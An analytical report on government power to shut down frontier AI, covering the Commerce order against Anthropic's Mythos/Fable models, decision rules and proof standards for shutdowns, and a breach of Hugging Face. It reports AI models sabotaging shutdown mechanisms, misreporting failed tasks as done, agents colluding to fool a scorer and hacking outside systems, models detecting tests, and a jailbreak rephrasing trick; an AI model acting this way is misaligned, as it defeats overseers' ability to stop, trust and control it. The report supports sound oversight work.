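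Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a written order, and Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic needed a licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees, and the requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

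Lutnick did not order a shutdown, and American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the rule also covered a Canadian in Seattle. The order therefore ended access for all users of a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

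Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown did make the order's drawbacks very visible, but nobody has described a narrower measure that Anthropic could have put in place that evening.

Anthropic shut the model down less than five hours after the letter, so a company willing to comply can withdraw a hosted model, one that runs on servers it controls, within an evening. Anthropic's other models kept running. But this was about as easy a case as a government could hope for. Anthropic objected but obeyed, so nobody learned whether officials could have forced it to. Users had no copies of the weights. Officials feared that people would misuse the model, not that it would act on its own, and it did not resist. Anthropic also kept the model and worked on its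 safeguards while the public had no access.

### Eighteen days under the order

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan. On 23 June an American customer, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, sued the government to have the order set aside.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented and let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to text quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes some sense because the government could vet a short list of organisations but not the public.

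Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic made commitments on security and future releases. He reserved the right to reimpose them, as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

### Was sending a prompt to Fable an export?

The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. This avoids the public consultation that a new rule would normally require. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* treats the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

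Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

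The order could stand only if the regulations covered the model and using it counted as exporting it. The regulations cover "technology", meaning roughly the information a person needs to develop, produce or use some other controlled item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Lutnick did not identify any such item. The law firm thinks this was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

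The harder problem is that nothing obviously left Anthropic's computers. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign engineer with direct access to the weights probably falls under this rule. An ordinary user sends questions and receives answers without ever seeing the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release.

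BIS's record supports the sceptics. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS authority over remote access. As Mayer Brown observes, the bill makes sense only if Congress thought BIS lacked that authority.

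The government could answer that access to a model amounts to release because it allows distillation, in which a competitor sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But the regulations do not treat ordinary compiled software as a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it, and according to Harvard Law Review, there is no reason to treat distillation differently.

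The government could instead treat the model's answers as the export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that a reply containing what someone needs to build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. This is the better argument, since such a reply plainly reaches the user. It would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch those answers. Lutnick did not make this argument, since his order controlled the models and did not mention their outputs.

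A provision about military intelligence in China or Russia is also an odd basis for a worldwide restriction that bars civilians in countries such as Denmark. According to four members of Congress from both parties, the 2018 act requires an interagency process and public notice before the government identifies a technology as one to control. Kessler told the House committee that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not need one. That may be right for an ordinary letter under section 744.22, but it is less clear for the interim controls in the 2018 act.

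Because of these problems, lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. On 15 June, the day before the letter became public, Rozenshtein found the authority "facially plausible" but already doubted that remote use was an export. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, which lost access because it employs developers in Canada, argued that the order was unlawful. According to its complaint, as reported in TechRadar's *Way out of line*, no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model.

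The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument about ordinary users, though an order covering only the weights would have been much easier to defend. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which removed the most obvious reason for a court to rule.

### What the government knew

The best-documented evidence is Amazon's report, which outsiders know mostly through people Anthropic showed it to. One of them was Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and says Anthropic did not pay her. In a passage from The Atlantic quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), she says the researchers gave Fable deliberately insecure code. Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code", and some manual steps followed. She considered this normal defensive work.

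On 12 June Anthropic said that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, and that the report it believed had prompted the order showed a few minor, known flaws. Its fuller account on 30 June added that, in one case, Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, cutting foreigners off from Fable did not deprive anyone in China of that ability. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

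The administration considered the finding far more serious. A White House official told Politico that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An administration official told Axios that rival models were not comparable threats because they fell short of Mythos.

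Anthropic and the government disagreed partly because Anthropic was describing what Amazon had got Fable to do, while officials were worried about what someone might get it to do later. A narrow bypass is some evidence that a wider one exists, and Anthropic expected that people would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a broad range of harmful abilities. But it had said so when it released Fable, and the government did not object then. The Amazon report could justify the order only if it made a wider failure much more likely, and nobody has published an analysis showing that it did.

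Concerns about Chinese access may have been another reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source who said officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. The Washington Post, as summarised by Herrera and Nolan, reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of Chinese ties. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

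This would explain why the government cited a rule on foreign military intelligence, which fits a concern about who had access to Mythos much better than a concern about jailbreaks. Anthropic says that it revoked the telecommunications company's access when asked, and that nobody raised Chinese access during the talks about the jailbreak.

In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four representatives asked Lutnick for the missing information. They wanted to see the technical evaluations behind the order and to know who had prepared them, whether other models had the same capability and what standard the department had applied. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

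Kessler answered little of this when he testified in July. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred her to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing body. Anthropic says the center tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". The order may still have been justified, since strong safeguards can have flaws. But the government has not published its own finding or said how sure it had to be before it acted.

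### Was the order justified?

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the order as the cautious choice. It argues that if officials thought a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, they were right to cut off access first and debate the technical merits afterwards, because a government can reverse a mistaken suspension but not an attack. Despite its legal doubts, Mayer Brown agrees that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

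Anthropic itself had also called models of this class too dangerous for general release without safeguards, and officials had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb. They told Politico they were therefore baffled when he would not take the model down to fix a known weakness. Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic's side denies having refused to resolve the problem. Within three weeks of the order, the company had built a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which is a significant drawback if the technique was as minor as Anthropic says.

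Critics reply that the suspension was dangerous because defenders also lost the tool. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter calling for an end to the restrictions. Foreign governments and companies had been using Mythos to find holes in critical systems, and the order cut them off too. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it "baffling" that the same government was loosening controls on advanced chips for China. If a hospital's software went unrepaired for 18 days, restoring the model may not undo the consequences.

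Anthropic objected that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop all new releases. The government did not apply it across the industry, which led others to suspect that the order was connected to an earlier dispute. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use its models for mass domestic surveillance or in autonomous weapons. Sacks insisted that the two disputes were unrelated, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this harder to believe when he celebrated the order as a vindication of the Pentagon's decision. The connection remains unproven, but a published standard would have given officials a way to answer the suspicion.

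Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) makes the more general criticism that banning one model gives a short delay at best, because other frontier models are probably only months behind and open-source ones less than a year. That delay might be useful if governments acted during it. In this case, Anthropic used the time to repair a classifier and to begin drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

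Few of the order's critics objected to governments having such a power at all. Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic repeated the point while complying, and asked for a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Adam Thierer, who also objects to a mandated kill switch, was more hostile and called the order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI.

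The order also affected how other companies release models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that system. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's partial reprieve, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and called the limit a short-term step.

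## What should trigger a shutdown, and how strong must the evidence be?

A shutdown rule needs a trigger (the event or finding that permits the shutdown) and a standard of proof (how sure the decision-maker must be that the trigger has occurred). The Commerce Department published neither for its June order. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarising Rozenshtein, describes a government with enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for "when or by what standard" to use it. In October, Klaassen and Frazier still found it dangerously unclear when a kill switch would be justified (*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, 2026).

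### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | How early it comes | How it errs | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that has happened | Last | Few false alarms, but often too late | Keep each incident below the threshold, or deny that AI caused it |
| Observed behaviour, such as resisting a stop | Usually before serious harm | Mistakes confusion for intent, and misses what a system hides | A model behaves well when watched, or an outsider provokes it |
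| Measured dangerous capability | Possibly before release | Catches models that would never hurt anyone, and misses abilities the testers failed to draw out | The developer picks easy tests, or the model underperforms on purpose |
| Forecast | Earliest | Nobody knows the error rate | The forecaster picks the assumptions |

Harm is the easiest trigger to prove but the least useful for prevention. Rules on reporting AI incidents face the same timing problem as shutdown rules. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU AI Act and SB 53, a California law on frontier models, mostly require confirmed harm before a company has to report anything. Under SB 53, the escape or theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may notice the weights leaving but is unlikely to see what happens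 to them afterwards.

High thresholds fail in a different way, by missing the combined harm of many smaller incidents with one cause. SB 53's threshold applies to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour, each of which would count as a minor incident. Still, harm does get officials to act, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) acknowledges that governments may need an actual emergency before they worry enough to restrict AI.

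Behaviour gives earlier warning. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven indicators, including deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. Such behaviour is hard to interpret, even when it seems to make a clear case for an emergency order. In tests by Palisade Research that the paper describes, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

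Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was working through maths problems when it learned that asking for the next one would shut it down. It complied immediately in 7% of 1,000 runs, though the researchers counted even a pause to save its work as a failure. When the model was warned to expect the shutdown and told to comply, it did so in 84% of runs. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied every time, even after being told that a newer model would replace it. The researchers attributed the earlier failures to ambiguous instructions rather than a survival drive.

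A commenter on the post objected that protecting itself to finish a task is the reasoning people fear from a more capable model, and that developers can't write an instruction for every case. This is a good objection, but it concerns future systems more than the one tested. For a shutdown rule, the cause of the behavior affects how likely the system is to do something worse, but not whether the operator can stop it today, because an agent that disables its off switch keeps running even if it acted out of confusion.

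Officials also can't rely on a system to report its own misconduct. In *CURA* (2026), an agent doing ordinary desktop tasks claimed to have finished in 64 of its 71 failed runs and never declared a failure. An outside monitor that watched its actions gave a median of 31 steps' warning while keeping false alarms within a set limit.

Some real misbehaviour does not justify shutting down a model. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer to make him change his mind after he rejected its contribution to a software library. Few people would withdraw a frontier model from millions of users over such an incident.

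A model's capabilities can trigger a shutdown before any misconduct occurs. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends "tripwire capabilities", abilities beyond which work must stop until the developers have effective safeguards. It is sensible to agree on these in advance because a company with a finished model has an incentive to dispute the definitions. The companies' own versions were weak at the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on their commitment to halt when safeguards fall short. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. Meta's criterion applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat, which seems to exempt a second model that enables the same threat.

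Another weakness is that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report also finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A model may therefore pass a test only because it detected that it was being tested.

Forecasts of loss of control could provide the earliest evidence for a shutdown, and researchers have begun to test them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, scored 13 frontier models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores, because they theorised that loss of control requires all three at once, and compared the results with 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure if the model achieved a harmful goal without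 being detected by GPT-4.1, a weaker model. The correlation between a model's overall score and its average failure rate was 0.84, but 0.57 across individual models and scenarios.

This is encouraging, but 13 models is a small sample and the failures were staged. The score could help a regulator decide which model to inspect first, but a shutdown decision depends on whether the chance of a real catastrophe is 1% or 0.01%, which the regulator can't determine from the score.

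Gomez and colleagues would allow action before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences. They call for immediate escalation if a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, its weights escape, or its developer loses control of it. They borrowed the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. The criteria are sensible, but requiring harm to be "likely" is too strict when the potential loss is very large, because even a small probability of it can mean a large expected loss.

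### When is a shutdown worth its cost?

Suppose a shutdown costs C, the threatened loss is L, and the shutdown prevents that loss with probability e. Let p be the probability that the threat is real. Leaving the system on costs pL on average. Shutting it down costs C for certain, plus (1 − e)pL for the cases where the threat is real and the shutdown fails. Shutting down is therefore cheaper when:

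C + (1 − e)pL < pL

Subtracting (1 − e)pL from both sides leaves C < epL, so the rule is to act when:

p > C/(eL)

If a shutdown costs $5 billion and has an even chance of preventing a $1 trillion loss, the threshold is 5/(0.5 × 1,000), or 1%. The $5 billion is illustrative but not unreasonable. Losing all its revenue for as long as the June order lasted would cost Anthropic about $3.2 billion at its July rate of about $178 million a day, excluding any losses to its customers.

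American negligence law has a similar rule. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. The shutdown rule adds e because a shutdown may not work. If copies of a system are already running elsewhere and e is only 5%, the threshold rises to 10%. A government with a poor kill switch therefore needs stronger evidence before using it, which is a reason to build a more effective one.

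### What one alarm proves

Suppose one AI system in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous systems but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 systems, 100 are dangerous and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 9% of the 1,098 flagged systems are dangerous.

If a second monitor with the same error rates, and errors independent of the first's, then checks the flagged systems, it will flag about 98 of the dangerous ones and 10 of the harmless ones. A system flagged by both monitors therefore has about a 91% chance of being dangerous. A third independent alarm would raise that to 99.9%.

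Under the rule, one alarm is enough to justify a shutdown, because the 9% chance that it is correct is well above the 1% threshold. Ten out of eleven such shutdowns would still be mistakes. Shutting down all 1,098 systems would cost about $5.5 trillion and prevent about $49.5 trillion in losses, but an official who had just made ten mistakes in a row would have trouble defending the policy to the public.

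Monitors in 2026 are also much worse than the one in this example. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether AI monitors could recognise the decisions by an agent that its user should hear about. In one of the better results, a monitor using GLM-5.3 caught 76% of them and wrongly flagged 12% of the other cases. On another set, GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% but wrongly flagged 84%. That task is different from, and probably subtler than, spotting a dangerous system. But if a shutdown monitor had GLM-5.3's rates, one alarm would raise the probability of danger from 0.1% to only 0.6%, too little to justify the $5 billion shutdown. Two independent alarms would raise it to about 4%.

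In computer security, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts had any link to a real attack.

### Where the rule fails

The rule needs a value for p, which is often unknown. The 1-in-1,000 figure above is an assumption, and it means little unless it covers the same period as the alarm. If the chance of a real catastrophe-level threat were 1 in 1,000 each day, the chance of at least one within a year would be about 31%. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults rated the possibility that AI will "someday destroy humanity" as at least a moderate risk, but a poll of public worry cannot give the odds for a particular system. There is also no agreement on how much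 risk to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that governments have not yet set risk tolerances for AI like those for nuclear systems, and want the public to have a say in setting them.

Correlated alarms can mislead officials, because two monitors that use the same model or read the same logs tend to make the same mistakes. If a harmless system that set off the first monitor has an even chance of setting off the second, two alarms put the probability that the system is dangerous at about 16%, not the 91% it would be if the monitors' errors were independent. If the second monitor always repeats the first one's mistakes, its alarm adds almost nothing. A second alarm is most useful when it comes from a different kind of evidence, such as network traffic that confirms a suspicion raised by reading the system's reasoning.

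False alarms also do cumulative damage that the formula leaves out. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate that checks a harmless system every day will wrongly flag it three or four times a year. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) warns of a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect, in which operators stop treating alerts as emergencies. The next shutdown is then slower, so e falls. C may also rise if customers leave for a less cautious supplier.

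The formula also fails for irreversible harm. If L is human extinction and its value is set at infinity, the threshold falls to zero and any suspicion justifies shutting down everything, a conclusion few people accept. A finite but enormous L avoids this, but the answer then depends mostly on an arbitrary estimate. The formula is still useful for identifying which assumption two opponents disagree about, but officials shouldn't treat its output as a measurement.

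### "Irrefutable" and the standards courts use

Courts do not require irrefutable evidence, even to imprison someone for life. The percentages below are conventional approximations, and judges usually refuse to put numbers on the higher standards. The third column shows how expensive a shutdown would have to be before each standard made economic sense, calculated by applying the rule in reverse with L kept at $1 trillion and e at 0.5.

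| Standard | Rough probability | Shutdown cost that would justify it | Independent alarms needed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible evidence | No agreed figure | – | Perhaps one |
| Preponderance of the evidence, used in most civil cases | Over 50% | $250 billion | Two |
| Clear and convincing evidence | About 75% | $375 billion | Two |
| Beyond reasonable doubt, used in criminal cases | About 95% | $475 billion | Three |
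| Irrefutable | 100% | $500 billion | No number is enough |

Criminal courts require such strong proof because convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one. With a dangerous AI system, failing to shut it down may be worse than shutting it down unnecessarily. Applying the criminal standard would then mean treating an unnecessary shutdown that costs $5 billion as though it cost $475 billion.

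A law can demand strong proof of what a system did while setting a low threshold for the risk of catastrophe. A court might be 95% sure that a system hid its actions from a monitor and still think the chance of catastrophe is only 2%. A statute could require clear and convincing evidence of the hiding, which has already happened and left records, and only a small probability of disaster. This would protect a company against rumours without requiring anyone to prove that a disaster will happen. The AI Kill Switch Act partly does this, since its trigger is a "covered incident" that has already occurred. The draft treaty's standard, "credible evidence" of an intention to build superintelligence, gives an accused state much less protection.

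Governments adopted a mild version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration at the UN's 1992 environment summit. It holds that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version, used in the 2023 pause letter, requires developers to prove safety. The mild version fits the decision rule well, but the stronger one overlooks the dangers of shutdowns themselves, which defenders discovered when they lost Mythos 5 in June.

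### How close must the danger be?

Several proposals require the threat to be imminent, a standard with a long history in the law of war. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its force had been proportionate. Lawyers still call these requirements the Caroline test.

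Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some read this literally, so that no state may strike first. Others think the older right to meet an imminent attack survived the Charter. In 2002 the United States went further and argued that states could act against terrorists and weapons of mass destruction even without knowing when or where an attack would come. Critics replied that any government can call a distant danger imminent. In 1981 the Security Council had unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel described as a future threat.

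For AI, the dispute is whether to measure imminence by the time until the harm or the time until the last good chance to prevent it. Suppose a system will copy its weights to unknown computers tonight and cause a disaster next year. The disaster is not imminent in Webster's sense, but tonight may be the only time a shutdown would work. The second measure makes more sense for AI, though it gives officials more room to exaggerate.

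A government that orders a company on its own territory to turn off a server isn't attacking another state, so it has no obvious need to meet the Caroline test for using force in self-defence. That test should apply in full to bombing a foreign data centre. Congress could avoid much litigation by defining "imminent" in the FRONTIER Act.

### The case for a high bar

The most persuasive reason to demand strong evidence is that a low standard is easy to abuse. An official who has to show only a 1% risk can do so for almost any frontier model, including one made by a company the administration dislikes. A competitor or hostile state could also get a model taken offline by provoking it into alarming behaviour, without needing access to its servers.

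A second reason to require strong evidence is that alarms are often false, and a mistaken shutdown does more harm when people depend on the system. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* objects that a foreign government can cut Britain off from this technology "with the mere sending of a letter". A hospital or bank that runs on a model may have no replacement ready. C would then be much larger than the company's lost revenue, and under the rule a larger C raises the threshold. Someone who accepts the whole calculation can therefore still want a fairly high bar.

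But if people wait for certainty, a shutdown may come too late to work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define warning levels from 0 to 5. They think that by Level 4, when incidents are widespread and harm is measurable, the systems may already be in use at large scale. They add that AI systems can act faster than people can respond.

The alarm example suggests how little officials can delay a shutdown. After the first alarm, they could shut the system down at once, or wait for the second monitor and spare nearly all the harmless systems. On the figures above, waiting is better only if the shutdown would still have at least a 45% chance of working afterwards, compared with 50% if they acted at once. An hour's check may well keep the chance that high, but a month of hearings probably would not if the system can copy itself.

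The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general "evidence dilemma" in which acting early risks measures that fail or do harm, while waiting for conclusive proof leaves society exposed. Officials could abuse the power to order a shutdown, but published reasons, court review and automatic expiry would guard against this better than requiring proof, because they would restrain dishonest officials and still let honest ones act.

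### Matching the response to the evidence

Officials can take graduated measures short of a full shutdown, like those in the AI Kill Switch Act, and the decision rule shows why these are attractive. If cutting a model off from the internet costs $500 million and prevents the loss 20% of the time, it is worth doing once the probability of a threat passes 0.25%.

A full shutdown then costs another $4.5 billion and adds 30 percentage points of protection, so it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 1.5%. Having a cheaper step available raises the threshold for a shutdown. With GLM-5.3's error rates, one alarm puts the probability at 0.6%, which would justify cutting the connection, and a second independent alarm puts it at 4%, which would justify the shutdown.

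The evidence required can also depend on how long a halt lasts. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* would let any member of staff start a brief halt, but require approval from increasingly senior people for longer ones. A short halt needs little evidence because it does little harm if it is mistaken. Being able to reverse a shutdown also limits the harm from a mistake, whether or not AI systems have rights. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that even if some future AI systems were legal persons with rights, American law would permit suspending a dangerous one with its weights and state saved, whereas permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

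*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four successive stages, prevention, warning, response and reconstruction, and that the standards committee TC260 has adopted the same sequence for AI.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) matches the response to the type and severity of the incident. For accidents, such as automated systems driving each other out of control, he proposes circuit-breakers that act automatically and reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. For a system that deliberately resists, he prefers authorised escalation, which in the worst cases ends with shutting down power supplies. OpenAI seems to be moving towards automatic shutdown, since Axios reports that it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

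The scheme is useful once officials know what the problem is, but it does not cover detection or verification. As the Gemini experiment showed, someone who sees an agent disable its off switch cannot tell at first whether the cause is a muddled instruction or a hidden goal. Severity also differs from confidence. Weak evidence of an enormous danger and firm proof of a small one may call for the same modest step.

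Graduated responses have a serious weakness against a system that is trying to escape, because the first restriction may alert it. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system could leave dormant copies on other devices, and a slow sequence of warnings gives it time to do so. A rule that starts with mild steps should therefore let officials go straight to a full shutdown when they have good reason to think a system is copying itself.

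## Who would verify the evidence and give the order?

A shutdown order involves four tasks: establishing what the system did, judging how dangerous it is, ordering the stop, and checking afterwards whether the order was right. The AI Kill Switch Act gives most of this work, including the first appeal, to the secretary of homeland security. Several offices could share the tasks instead, because the people best able to read an AI system's logs are seldom the people voters have trusted to shut down a company's main product.

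### The July breach, day by day

The breach of Hugging Face is the best test so far of how quickly anyone can verify such evidence. In early July OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It had switched some safeguards off. An estimated 30–40% of the exercises cannot be solved in the way the instructions require, and many agents given one of these looked for a way to cheat.

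OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's disclosure and the outside investigators.

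| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI; staff let the evaluation continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server | 6 before |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations | 4 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 |
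| 20 July | OpenAI links the intrusion to its own agents | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly | 10 |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the research model and agrees terms with outside investigators | 18 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | 46 |

According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack on its own in hours, where such work would usually take days. It also told law enforcement. But it could not tell whose model had attacked it, or even whether that model ran on a company's servers or was an open-weight one.

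OpenAI had the evidence in its records, but nobody there was looking for it. On 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's network prompted staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up. The identification therefore took four days from the disclosure and relied on the two companies sharing information. An authority with the right to question every large developer on 16 July might have made the identification sooner, provided it knew what to ask for.

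The delays before the attack matter more, because a stop on 10 July would have prevented it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs or failed to act on them. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a shared message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that nobody needed to stop it. After the discovery of 5 July, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about and was testing again two days later. OpenAI concedes in its report that its incident-response leaders did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time. It let the test run even though it had the logs, the experts and an undisputed right to stop it.

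The reporting rule in the AI Kill Switch Act would hardly have helped. A company that treated the 27 June alert as a covered incident would have had 15 days to report it, until 12 July, the second day of the attack.

A government order on 20 July would have come a week after the attack ended. It could still have helped, because agents from another internal model had regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's network on 19 July. But checking that OpenAI had obeyed would have been difficult. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, then found another version on 29 July. An inspector who knew the company's systems less well would probably have taken longer to find it.

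### What the outside investigators could check

The outside investigators came from two non-profits, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. OpenAI invited them and set the scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Three people spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

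They received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. To test whether they had the right transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random, searched for the agent that had sent each one, and concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. This is a useful check on a company's selection of evidence, although OpenAI supplied the messages too.

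Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model, which was behind about 95% of the agents involved, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreed terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. They also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, both of which a minister would need to know when deciding whether to keep the model switched off.

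OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. The investigators say that they flag in the text every removal that matters to their conclusions. One flagged removal concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model.

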